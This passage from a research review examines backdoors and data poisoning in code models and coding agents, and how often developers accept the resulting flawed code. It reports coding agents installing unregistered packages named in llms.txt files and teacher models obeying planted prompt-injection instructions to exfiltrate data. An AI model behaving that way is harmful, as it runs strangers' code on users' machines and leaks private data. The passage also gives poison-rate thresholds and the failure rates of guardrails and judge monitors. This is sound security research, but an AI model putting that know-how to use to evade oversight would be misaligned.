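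The high poison rates would be a serious obstacle for an attacker who can only slip examples into another company's dataset, but not for one who publishes a finished model and chooses all the training data. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich and colleagues, security researchers at Microsoft, warn that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer, which is called remote code execution. Three of them also worked on Kerkoporta, so their warning is not independent support for its results. Research on agents that do other kinds of work provides better evidence of how many poisoned examples an attacker needs.

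### Three places to poison an agent

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested customer-service agents on τ-Bench, which simulates a shop and an airline, and web-browsing agents on the WebArena benchmark. The payload was a tool call that sent private information to the attacker's server. The customer-service agents leaked a customer's personal details, and the web agents leaked what the user had asked them to do. The researchers attacked at three points in an agent's development.

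The most direct attack adds poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data. The shop dataset had about 4,000 clean examples. Adding 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 gave a success rate of 1 per cent, but 100 gave 97 per cent. For the web agents, which had 45,000 clean examples, the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect was 225, and 454 gave a success rate of 99 per cent. The jump between 80 and 100 in the shop dataset is so steep that the exact threshold may well vary between training runs. Still, an outside supplier could plausibly contribute a hundred examples to a company's dataset, whereas Kerkoporta's 600 or 1,200 would be harder to get in.

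One reason for the difference may be that these tests closely resembled the training data. When Boisvert and colleagues gave airline requests to agents that they had poisoned with shop examples, the attack succeeded less often, especially on the smaller model:

| Poison rate | 3B model, shop | 3B model, airline | 7B model, shop | 7B model, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.0% | 1.0% | 99.7% | 82.1% |
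| 25% | 99.7% | 36.8% | 100% | 91.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 54.6% | 100% | 98.1% |

In Kerkoporta's models too, a higher poison rate mattered most on unfamiliar work. In the web experiments at a 5 per cent poison rate, a trigger made of natural text succeeded in 98.2 per cent of tasks, while a random string of the same length succeeded in only 8.4 per cent. Kerkoporta's keyword was also meaningless, which may partly explain its high poison rates, so attacks on coding agents may not need rates that high. On shop requests, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were as vulnerable as the one with 7 billion.

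In the second attack, the attacker supplies a backdoored base model, which an honest developer then fine-tunes on clean data. After fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples, the attack still succeeded in more than 90 per cent of the customer-service tasks. It succeeded every time on the web tasks, even though the developer used a clean version of the poisoned dataset. These backdoors were strong to begin with, since the poison rates were 50 and 25 per cent. In the main customer-service test, the clean training also adjusted the parameters in steps a tenth the size of those used to plant the backdoor. Training a smaller adapter with the larger steps didn't remove the backdoor either, but retraining the whole model more aggressively might have worked better.

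Boisvert and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning, but they predicted that it would not help if it rewarded only task outcomes, because the backdoored agents completed their tasks as well as clean ones did. Kerkoporta's second stage supports this prediction for one payload.

The third attack, environment poisoning, requires no access to the training data. Developers often collect examples by recording a strong model, the teacher, as it works through tasks, then train a smaller model on the record. An attacker who controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses can plant instructions there, a technique known as prompt injection. If the teacher obeys them and sends private data away, the smaller model learns from the record to do the same.

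This produced 200 poisoned examples out of 4,000 for customer service and 1,242 out of 54,000 for the web. In the web experiment, the poisoned examples had to pass two automatic checks that each record made sense. After training, the smaller models followed the planted instructions in 100 and 92 per cent of tasks, up from 17 and 41 per cent before training.

That comparison also helps answer an objection to Kerkoporta. Its attacker has to get a keyword into files that the victim's agent will read (the researchers put it there themselves), and anyone who can do that could plant instructions instead of tampering with the model. Boisvert and colleagues' figures suggest that training makes the attack much more reliable. But part of their increase may come from the fine-tuning itself, because the untrained web model completed fewer than 1 per cent of its ordinary tasks. A model fine-tuned on clean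 records would have been a fairer baseline.

### How the defences performed

Boisvert and colleagues first screened the training data with four guardrail models, language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. None caught more than 7.8 per cent of the directly poisoned examples. The one that caught the most also flagged 51.8 per cent of the clean customer-service examples, because those examples are full of addresses and card numbers.

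Planted instructions were easier to recognise in the web data, where a guardrail called AprielGuard found 69.3 per cent of the poisoned records without any false alarms. This would still have left about 380 poisoned records in the dataset, more than the 225 at which the direct attack had begun to work. On the customer-service data, no guardrail caught more than 20.8 per cent.

Guardrails that monitored the finished agents as they ran did little better. Two of them reduced the direct attack's success on the web tasks from 100 per cent to about 94 and 95 per cent, and had no effect on the 7B customer-service agent. Watch the Weights looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's parameters. It flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97 per cent of the harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless web tasks, so it barely distinguished attacks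 from harmless tasks.

The most promising results came from asking OpenAI's GPT-5 models to judge each action:

| Judge | Web: attacks caught | Web: false alarms | Customer service: attacks caught | Customer service: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 0% | 23.1% | 34.3% |

Boisvert and colleagues attribute the gap between the two settings to context, because sending data to another system is sometimes part of an agent's job. Their instructions to the judges may also have contributed. They told the judges of the web agents to look for attempts to send data out, but didn't mention this to the judges of the customer service agents, even though it was the attack. Properly instructed judges might therefore do better on customer service than these results suggest, and much stronger models have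 since appeared. Context would matter for coding agents too, because they routinely install packages and run scripts from the internet.

### Backdoors without training

An attacker may not need to train a model to backdoor it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons can make a capable agent issue an attacker's command. The technique, called Lazarus, repurposes rarely active neurons (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). In one example, a change of date led the agent to download and run the attacker's code during a routine task.

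The attacker must be able to alter the model's stored parameters. A compromised account or storage system could allow this, so the threat extends to models that a company developed itself.

Lazarus is easier to detect than a backdoor from fine-tuning if the original parameters are available. Ordinary fine-tuning changes parameters broadly, whereas Lazarus makes large changes in a few places. The Microsoft team found that advanced AI agents could spot these changes. Comparing parameters with the originals would probably not distinguish Kerkoporta's models from ordinary fine-tuned ones, because their backdoors came from fine-tuning. Records of a model's origin also have limits. *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 survey of attacks on AI agents, notes that they make a model's history more transparent but do not establish that it behaves safely.

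Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. Attackers have simpler ways to reach developers' machines. For example, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two poisoned releases of Microsoft's own agent framework that stole credentials without any change to a model.

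## Malicious links and insecure code in deployed systems

Deployed code models produce scam addresses and insecure code even when nobody is known to have tampered with them. Such output is therefore weak evidence that someone attacked the model. Criminals can also exploit these mistakes without altering the model.

### Scam addresses in code from ordinary models

In November 2024, a ChatGPT user asked for a script to buy tokens on a cryptocurrency trading platform. The platform had no official API for this, and ChatGPT's code used one run by thieves. The script sent them the private key to the user's wallet, which no legitimate service would request. The user spent several rounds debugging the script with ChatGPT without noticing this, and lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running the final version.

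*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and tests how often other models make the same mistake. The thieves had posted documentation for their service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers use, so ChatGPT may have learned the address in training. It could also have found it through a web search.

The researchers began with two lists of known scam sites, about 307,000 entries in all, and found 28,570 pages that they could still read. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout turned the text of these pages into 265,114 programming requests. The team then gave the requests to those three models and to DeepSeek-V3, extracted the web addresses from the resulting code and checked them with three services that detect malicious sites. A program counted as malicious if any service flagged any of its addresses.

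Across twelve pairings of a model that wrote requests with a model that wrote code, an average of 4.24 per cent of programs were malicious, with each pairing weighted equally. The rate ranged from 3.19 per cent, when DeepSeek-V3 answered requests written by Llama, to 5.94 per cent, when GPT-4o answered requests written by GPT-4o mini. In total, 43,813 of about 1.06 million programs were malicious, or 4.15 per cent.

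### What the audit's percentages measure

The audit cannot show how often the models produce scam addresses in ordinary use, because every request in it came from a scam page. The team had told the models to write requests that would lead to that specific page and mention its distinctive features. GPT-4o's rate of one in 24 applies only to such requests. If one in a thousand real programming requests resembled them, and the others never led to a scam address, the overall rate would be about one in 24,000, but nobody knows what share of real requests do resemble them.

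The higher percentages come from a more selective test. All four models had produced malicious code for 3,150 of the requests, or 1.2 per cent. Of these, 1,991 explicitly mentioned a known scam address. The researchers kept a random 400 of those and all 1,159 of the others, then removed 182 that did not really ask for code. They gave the remaining 1,377 requests to seven models released in 2025:

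| Model | Malicious, out of all requests | Malicious, out of completed programs | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 22.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 37.8% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 44.1% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 47.9% | 0.9% |

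Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead came from refusals. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, the difference between it and GPT-5 was no longer statistically significant. All seven are now well behind the best available models, and the audit has no figures for models released in 2026.

The team also retested GPT-4o on November 21, 2025, and 50.04 per cent of its programs were malicious. The percentage is again out of the 1,377 requests, which the team had chosen because GPT-4o and three other models had already failed on every one. Chen, Saba and colleagues warn that rates on this set come from a stress test and do not estimate how often developers would receive such code.

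They suggest that GPT-4o's rate fell from 100 to 50 per cent because OpenAI had updated the model. That may be right, but some fall was likely even without an update. A hosted model's answers vary a little from run to run, so a set of requests chosen because the model failed once will include some on which it usually succeeds. The detection services may also have changed their verdicts on some addresses. The retest is a fairer baseline for the newer models than the original 100 per cent, and DeepSeek V3.1 did hardly better than GPT-4o did in the retest.

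### Where the addresses came from

The researchers conclude that scam sites have contaminated training data on a large scale. Their results partly support this, but the one request they follow through every step has a simpler explanation. It named a Bitcoin service whose name was also a web domain, and all four original models built an address from that domain. The models could have done this without seeing the site in training. Grok's code labeled the address as an assumption for the user to check. The researchers kept the request because its domain differed from the one in their scam list.

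The same doubt applies to the overlap between the models. All four had 2,029 malicious domains in common but only 1,119 full addresses. Chen, Saba and colleagues take the shared domains as a sign that the companies trained on the same parts of the web. But models that took a name from the request and guessed the rest of the address would produce a similar pattern.

The audit shows that ordinary models can give users a scammer's address. The team did not fine-tune any model or add anything to its training data, so the audit does not show that anyone trained the models to do this in the way that Pelrine and colleagues trained GPT-4.

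General safety filters rarely caught the malicious code. NVIDIA's filter flagged at most 0.7 per cent of any model's malicious programs, OpenAI's flagged none, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.43 per cent. Letting GPT-4o search the web and telling it to check its addresses reduced its rate of malicious programs from 50.04 to 29.41 per cent. The researchers recommend checking every address in generated code against lists of malicious sites, and knew of no production model that did this. Such a check would almost by definition have caught the malicious programs in this audit, because the audit used similar lists to identify them.

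### How often unaltered models write insecure code

Insecure code is much more common than scam addresses, though its frequency also depends heavily on the test. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's research centre CSET, tested early 2024 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three open-weight models with 7 billion parameters each. Each model received the same 67 requests for programs in C, where programmers must manage memory themselves and can easily make dangerous mistakes.

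A program called ESBMC then searched for inputs that would make the code break a safety rule, such as reading beyond the end of a list. It found at least one bug in about 48 per cent of the samples and verified about 30 per cent as free of the bugs it checks for. The rest did not compile or produced no verdict. Among the samples with a verdict, about 62 per cent had a bug. Every model produced buggy code for at least 40 per cent of the requests.

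The requests came from a set designed to provoke common security mistakes. One asked for a program that reads a number and adds a constant to it. The likely mistake is to ignore numbers too large for the memory reserved for them. Ji and colleagues therefore call their result "a rough upper bound" on the insecure code that models produce with little intervention. Also, not every bug is exploitable. The researchers did not give the requests to human programmers, so the test does not show whether the models were worse than people.

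Their review of earlier research includes a study by Fu and colleagues of 452 pieces of code that GitHub Copilot had written in public projects. Fu and colleagues found security weaknesses in 32.8 per cent of the Python samples and 24.5 per cent of the JavaScript ones. Because programmers had kept this code, the figures are better evidence of what ends up in software than a test of raw output is.

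FloatDoor reports a newer baseline, in which 11.8 per cent of Qwen3-8B's answers were flawed before the harmful behaviour was added. This does not show that models had improved since the CSET test, because the two tests used different tasks and methods of finding flaws.

### Why a planted flaw is hard to attribute

Suppose an investigator finds a flaw in code from a suspect model. How much this says about tampering depends on how often an unaltered model would write the same flaw:

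odds of tampering after the finding = odds before × P(flaw | tampered model) ÷ P(flaw | unaltered model)

If a tampered model writes a particular flaw 60 per cent of the time and an unaltered one does so 48 per cent of the time, finding the flaw in one program multiplies the odds that the model was tampered with by only 1.25. If the unaltered model writes the flaw 1 per cent of the time, the finding multiplies those odds by 60. But if one model in 10,000 has been tampered with, the probability that this one was is still only about 0.6 per cent.

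Testing more programs makes tampering easier to detect, but many more are needed if the unaltered model also writes the flaw often. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 48 to 58 per cent in the share of flawed programs, at the 5 per cent significance level, takes about 390 programs from each model. If the unaltered model never writes the flaw and the tampered one writes it 10 per cent of the time, 29 programs from the tampered model give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The comparison also requires a clean copy of the model, which a customer of a closed service may not have.

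The rate for one flaw can differ greatly from the overall rate. For instance, before Aghakhani and colleagues poisoned the smaller CodeGen model, it wrote code with the path traversal flaw but never wrote the direct Jinja call.

Careless training data, as well as deliberate tampering, could explain a clear rise in malicious links or vulnerable code. It would be harder for careless data to explain a flaw that appears only in one company's files, or the same unfamiliar address in answers to unrelated requests. A known scam address in a single answer is weak evidence of tampering, since the models in the Scam2Prompt audit produced thousands of such addresses without any known tampering.

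### Package names that models invent

Programs usually rely on packages, which are ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Code models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) was the largest early study of code models recommending packages that do not exist. It tested 16 models on 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2 per cent of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 per cent. The samples contained 205,474 different invented package names.

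Across all the models, 19.7 per cent of the recommended packages did not exist. This is so close to the average for open models because they supplied most of the recommendations. It does not mean that a fifth of the programs contained an invented package. An older test by the company Vulcan Cyber, which Ji and colleagues summarise, counted answers instead. ChatGPT named at least one nonexistent package in more than 80 of 227 answers about Python and more than 40 of 201 about Node.js, a system for running JavaScript.

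An invented package name does little harm while it is unclaimed, because the installation fails. But package registries let anyone publish under an unused name. An attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can publish malware under one of them and wait for someone to install it, a practice known as slopsquatting. A coding agent may run the installation command itself.

The attacker needs a package name that models will invent again. To test how often names recur, Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced invented names, ten more times each. According to a summary by Socket, a company that sells protection against malicious packages, 43 per cent of the names came back every time and 39 per cent never did.

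Later studies suggest that the problem is smaller in stronger models but has not disappeared. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers eight open models and four programming languages, and every model invented some packages. Larger versions of the same model had invention rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower than smaller ones. In Python, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 35.6 per cent of its packages, and one with 6.7 billion invented 12.6 per cent. In Rust, a less common language, the larger model still invented 44.8 per cent.

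The result again depends on the averaging method. Across all four languages, 39.2 per cent of the smaller model's packages were invented, but the average rate per prompt was 21.9 per cent. Evidently, the prompts that produced many packages also produced a higher proportion of invented ones.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025) tested newer models on requests that had led ChatGPT to write vulnerable code in real conversations. The answers from five models used 403 different Python modules, of which 47 (12 per cent) did not exist. This share counts each module once, and the most common modules were all real, so a user would meet an invented one less often than 12 per cent suggests. The researchers found that the newer models' mistakes were mostly isolated and that different models rarely invented the same name, which would make slopsquatting harder.

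A larger test in 2026 had results more favorable to attackers. According to *Slopsquatting Is Not Over* (2026), an independent researcher repeated Spracklen and colleagues' study on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and found 127 names that all five had invented. In April, 53 of them were still unregistered. Both findings can be true, because even if shared names are a small fraction of all invented names, a researcher who collects enough answers may find many of them. An attacker needs only a few shared names, and a package registered under one of them could reach users of all five models.

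Models invent web addresses in the same way. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls registering such addresses "phantom squatting". A coding assistant might invent an address for a company's benefits portal, which an attacker could then register. The result would resemble the altered links in the GPT-4 experiment, but the attacker would exploit the model's mistakes without needing to train it.

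### Unclaimed names in documentation for AI tools

A model can also pick up an unsafe package or domain name from documentation written for models. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, which describes the site in a form that AI tools can easily read. In August 2026, researchers reported that some of these files on large companies' sites mentioned packages or web domains that nobody owned.

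TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a scan of 6,214 live domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. The scan found 8,265 files named llms.txt or llms-full.txt. Of these, 120, each on a different site, pointed to at least one unregistered package or domain. That is 1.5 per cent of the files and 1.9 per cent of the domains. Possible causes include typing errors, renamed or abandoned packages, and text invented by a model.

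The researchers, who work for an Israeli start-up, registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. The first contact came within an hour, as Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) also reports. It came from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. The researchers identified Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes among the tools that had installed the packages.

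This is stronger evidence of danger than a count of invented names, because real machines inside companies ran a stranger's code. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many agents read the files without installing anything. Correcting the documentation would remove these particular vulnerabilities, but an agent that treats any document as a source of commands would still be vulnerable to future errors.

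### The search for a deliberately poisoned model

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning a widely used code model to make it write malicious links or insecure code. Semgrep said in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. Its statement did not cover closed models such as GPT or Claude, whose makers hold most of the evidence that could reveal an attack.

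The lack of a confirmed case is only modest evidence that no attack has happened. Semgrep points out that a backdoor aimed at one particular user would be especially hard to find. A company can keep records of prompts and answers, but it can't tell from them whether someone has changed the model's parameters. If a careful attacker chose a common flaw, an investigator might not be able to distinguish it from an ordinary mistake. But a crude attack on a popular model, such as one that put the same unfamiliar address in many programs, would probably have been noticed.

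The $2,500 theft is the closest known case to an attack through training data. Thieves spread false documentation on sites where model developers often collect text, and ChatGPT then recommended their service. But the thieves may only have been trying to deceive people who searched those sites. If the service's address did reach ChatGPT through its training data, that could have been an accident.

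### A malicious extension in Cursor's marketplace

In October 2026, an attacker replaced Anthropic's Claude Code extension with a malicious copy in the extension marketplace for Cursor, a code editor built around AI models. The attacker reached developers this way without altering a model.

According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the copy was available for about eleven hours on October 29 and affected at most 5,000 users. It collected details such as the user's name, email address and working folders, and tried to set up a lasting backdoor through SSH, a standard way to log in to a computer remotely. The backdoor would have given the attacker much the same control as the strongest payload in the Kerkoporta experiments.

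The backdoor mostly failed because the malicious code contained errors and switching on the SSH service required administrator rights that the extension usually lacked. The extension could still add the attacker's login key to the machine, install programs that kept trying to connect, and send the collected details to the attacker's server. Cursor removed the extension the same day and worked with the hosting company to take the server offline. A later version of the notice lists two malicious releases of the extension instead of one.

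Three weeks later, Cursor said the intrusion had begun with a stolen access key for Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). The attacker later used another credential, found in data exposed from Cursor's internal system, to place the malicious copies directly on the servers that supplied the marketplace.

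The attacker thus needed stolen credentials and a modified program, both of which criminals used long before code models existed. Developers already trusted the extension's name, so the attacker did not have to persuade them to adopt an unfamiliar model or wait for a trigger to appear in their files. The extension was also much easier to investigate than a model would have been. Cursor could read the added code, identify the attacker's server and login key, and give users a simple way to check whether their machines were affected. One incident cannot show how often attackers prefer this route, especially as a poisoned model might have gone unnoticed for much longer than eleven hours.

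## Whether developers notice bad code before they use it

The success rates in the poisoning experiments measure how often a model writes bad code. Before that code can harm anyone, a developer has to accept it, and in many companies a colleague has to approve it. Two studies, both small, have given people deliberately corrupted suggestions, and almost nobody in either study noticed the problem.

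### Thirty programmers and a poisoned assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) combined an online survey with a laboratory study. Despite the paper's title, the laboratory study used a 6.1-billion-parameter version of CodeGen rather than ChatGPT. The researchers poisoned the model with the TrojanPuzzle method and connected it to the code editor Visual Studio Code.

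Thirty professional programmers from three companies took part in the study, in three groups of ten. One group had a generation tool, which wrote a whole piece of code from a request in English. Another had a completion tool, which suggested the next part of a line as they typed. The third had no AI tool. The researchers did not tell the programmers that the tools were poisoned.

The participants had to encrypt social security numbers, look up student records in a database and find the IP address of a domain. For the encryption task, the poisoned model suggested ECB, the weak mode from Schuster and colleagues' experiment, and a key written into the code. Its database query was open to injection, and its address lookup could let an outsider run commands on the machine. The table shows how many programmers handed in code with each flaw, with the number who took the flaw from the tool in brackets.

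| Flaw | Generation tool | Completion tool | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

One programmer without a tool failed the encryption task, so the first two figures in the last column are out of nine.

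The generation group accepted 33 of 40 planted flaws, and the completion group accepted 13 of 40. Many members of the completion group copied code from websites, and the tool made no suggestion when they pasted a finished piece. They never saw some of the planted flaws, so their lower count does not necessarily mean they were more alert.

The programmers without a tool did better, but not because they were more vigilant. Eight of them avoided command injection because the function they used is safe by default. Nine wrote the database flaw on their own, and the one who didn't told the researchers that this was an accident that came from changing the code until the errors stopped. Because programmers made this mistake so often without a tool, poisoning the model to produce it gained the attacker nothing.

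Because the study had no group with an unpoisoned AI tool, some of the gap between the generation group and the group without a tool may come from using any assistant at all. A clean CodeGen might also have suggested ECB now and then. The groups were also small, and Oh and colleagues appear to have treated 118 results from 30 people as separate trials in their significance test. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, can be applied to each flaw separately. It gives a p-value of about 0.005 for the difference in encryption mode between the same two groups. For command injection the p-value is 0.07, so chance remains a reasonable explanation for that difference.

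### What the programmers checked

Most of the generation group typed a short request, skimmed the answer and checked that it worked. A planted flaw passes this kind of check. Four of the ten were not confident that they understood their own code.

Errors made people less careful. One programmer with the completion tool had chosen a secure encryption mode but accepted the tool's suggestion of the insecure ECB mode while trying to fix an unrelated error. A security specialist in the generation group tried to create a random key but ran into errors and, short of time, used the fixed key instead. The same specialist protected the address lookup by rejecting two special characters. Oh and colleagues counted this as secure, but it would not stop every injected command, so the 70 per cent in the table may be slightly too low.

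Each group included four people who worked mainly in security. With the generation tool, these specialists accepted 11 of 16 planted flaws, while the other programmers accepted 22 of 24. With the completion tool, the specialists accepted a larger share than the others, 9 of 16 compared with 4 of 24. Oh and colleagues conclude that specialists are not necessarily better at resisting poisoned suggestions. Four specialists per group is too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

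The survey had 238 valid responses, nine in ten of them from students. About 51 per cent said they trusted completion tools "always" or "often", while 12 per cent said the same of generation tools. In the laboratory, people accepted far more bad code from generation tools, the kind survey respondents trusted less. The two groups were different people, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people who say they distrust a tool may still fail to check its code.

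In the same survey, Oh and colleagues showed respondents two pieces of code, each with a security flaw, and asked them to point to the faulty lines. Of the respondents, 18.5 per cent found the flaw in AES encryption, and only 8.4 per cent found both flaws. Unlike users of a poisoned assistant, the respondents knew there was something to find.

The laboratory tasks had nothing to do with the participants' real work, and several said they had hurried. They might take more care over code their employer was going to sell.

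### Altered answers from ChatGPT

In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) set no time limit. Their attack changed what reached the user without tampering with the model, using either hidden instructions in the user's ChatGPT account or a malicious browser extension. The study therefore shows what people accept, but not how easily someone can poison a model.

The 21 participants were mostly graduate students with formal security training. They used ChatGPT to write two Python programs, one that stored website comments in a database and one that encrypted text. Eight used a compromised account and 13 used the extension. Seven of the eight and ten of the 13 submitted code with both planted flaws, a total of 17 of 21, or 81 per cent (95 per cent Wilson interval, 60 to 92 per cent).

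The compromised account is more like a backdoored model than the extension is, because the flawed code appeared in ChatGPT's answer, where the user could read it. The extension left the answer on the screen unchanged and replaced the code when the user pressed the copy button, so someone who read the answer carefully would have checked the wrong code. The result for the compromised account, seven of eight with an interval of 53 to 98 per cent, is therefore more relevant.

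The four people who submitted clean code do not seem to have recognised the attack either. One typed everything by hand, so the extension had nothing to replace. Another noticed that the wrong text appeared when they pasted, but assumed a previous participant had left it there. The researchers attribute the other two cases to shortcomings in the attack.

Awareness of possible malicious code may well help developers avoid submitting it, but this study can't show that. Participants who said they had considered the possibility did submit fewer flaws (correlation −0.44, p = 0.04). Everyone submitted either both flaws or neither, though, so the correlation depends entirely on the four clean submissions, and none of those four participants had spotted a flaw.

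Some people noticed the bad code in an earlier round, when Ryu and colleagues first tried the extension on 22 others. They left these participants out of the main results because the extension did not yet work well, and classed four of them as resilient. One saw the database flaw and asked ChatGPT to avoid it. Another became suspicious when the browser marked the page as insecure, and found that the pasted code differed from the code on the screen. The main results include the pilot participants who worked with a compromised account.

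Across both rounds, 22 people submitted at least one planted flaw and four resisted, which would put the share who noticed at roughly 15 per cent. The estimate is rough because the unfinished extension may have been easier to spot than the later version. When the extension failed in the pilot, people mostly submitted clean code, so unaltered ChatGPT would probably not have written these flaws very often.

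Neither study planted a web address, so Pelrine and colleagues' guess that users would overlook an altered link has only indirect support, from developers' habit of checking little beyond whether code works. The ChatGPT user who lost $2,500 after several rounds of debugging is one example.

### Confidence in ordinary assistants

Researchers have studied unaltered assistants more often, with mixed results. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave five security-related tasks to 47 people, most of them students. Thirty-three could use Codex, an early OpenAI code model, and 14 could not. On four of the five tasks, the Codex group wrote secure code less often. In the database task, 36 per cent of the Codex group left the program open to injection, compared with 7 per cent of the others.

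The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for participants' backgrounds and the number of tests, the difference was not statistically significant on any single task. Across all tasks, it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056).

On every task, participants with Codex rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. Within the Codex group, those who trusted the model most tended to give the least secure answers. In a task about restricting access to files, participants with insecure answers rated their trust in the model at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers.

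Later studies have not confirmed that AI assistants make code less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers, including freelancers, to build part of a Flask website with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. Among working programs, the average security score out of five was 2.07 with the free version, 2.26 with the paid version and 1.81 without AI, but the differences were not statistically significant. Jost and colleagues also summarise two earlier experiments that found little or no harm. In one, students with an AI model produced security bugs at a rate at most 10 per cent higher than students without one. In the other, participants who used GitHub Copilot wrote more secure solutions to the harder of two problems.

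Developers in every group of the Gemini study made many mistakes. Cross-site scripting, the flaw in the standard Flask example of poisoning, affected 79 per cent of the programs that people wrote without AI, 85 per cent of those written with free Gemini and 66 per cent of those written with the paid version. If an attacker planted this flaw in such a project, the program would often have it already.

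In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professionals each do one task with Copilot and another without it. The tasks were to set up a secure connection and to obtain a user's permission to read a Gmail inbox. Copilot raised the share of people who got the Gmail program working from 45 to 91 per cent, but nobody produced a fully secure program with or without it.

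The participants knew that the researchers would judge their code's security, yet only two deliberately raised the subject with Copilot. One of them asked for a security review, received several warnings and left the code unchanged. After each task, participants rated whether they had solved it securely. They acknowledged that the code was insecure in only eleven of the 88 ratings, eight for code written without Copilot and three for code written with it. That difference may be due to chance.

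The effect of a non-malicious assistant seems to depend on the model and the task, but people have difficulty judging security with or without AI. An attacker relies on that difficulty. Better models may make it worse, because a developer who has received good code for months has less reason to inspect the next piece.

### Review by colleagues

In most companies, someone else is supposed to read the code after a developer accepts a suggestion. The developer submits the change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code. None of the laboratory studies included this review.

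*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

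The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, and the number of reviewers did not keep pace. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, so the number that no person reviewed must have grown about ninefold. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and the typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before.

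Despite all this, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier one fell slightly. As evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is how He and colleagues take it, this is reasonable, but it doesn't show that reviewers caught every security flaw. A team reverts a change after somebody notices a problem, usually because something has stopped working. A planted flaw leaves the program working, so nobody has a reason to look until an attacker uses it or a later inspection finds it. Even then, the team will often write a small fix instead of reverting the change, because other code may depend on it by then. As He and colleagues warn, reversions also miss defects and incidents, and the rising number of pull requests dilutes the share.

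The company is unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on what its developers could spend on the tools, so its figures may not be typical. But public projects show a similar pattern. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest.

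The subject of a change also affects how closely people review it. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that merged pull requests from coding agents had a median review time of 3.92 hours if they concerned security and 0.11 hours (less than seven minutes) if they did not. An attacker therefore has good reason to hide a flaw in a change that seems unrelated to security, such as a new page for a website.

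Reviewers describe themselves as more careful than these records suggest. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 62.5 per cent of respondents said they now check AI-written code more deeply, for instance by running it themselves or looking for security problems. The 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they were more likely to withhold approval from AI-written changes when they remained uncertain. Both surveys rely on self-reports, but the surveys and the records can both be right, because some reviewers may have become stricter while the growing number of changes left more code without any reviewer.

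### How many planted flaws would ship

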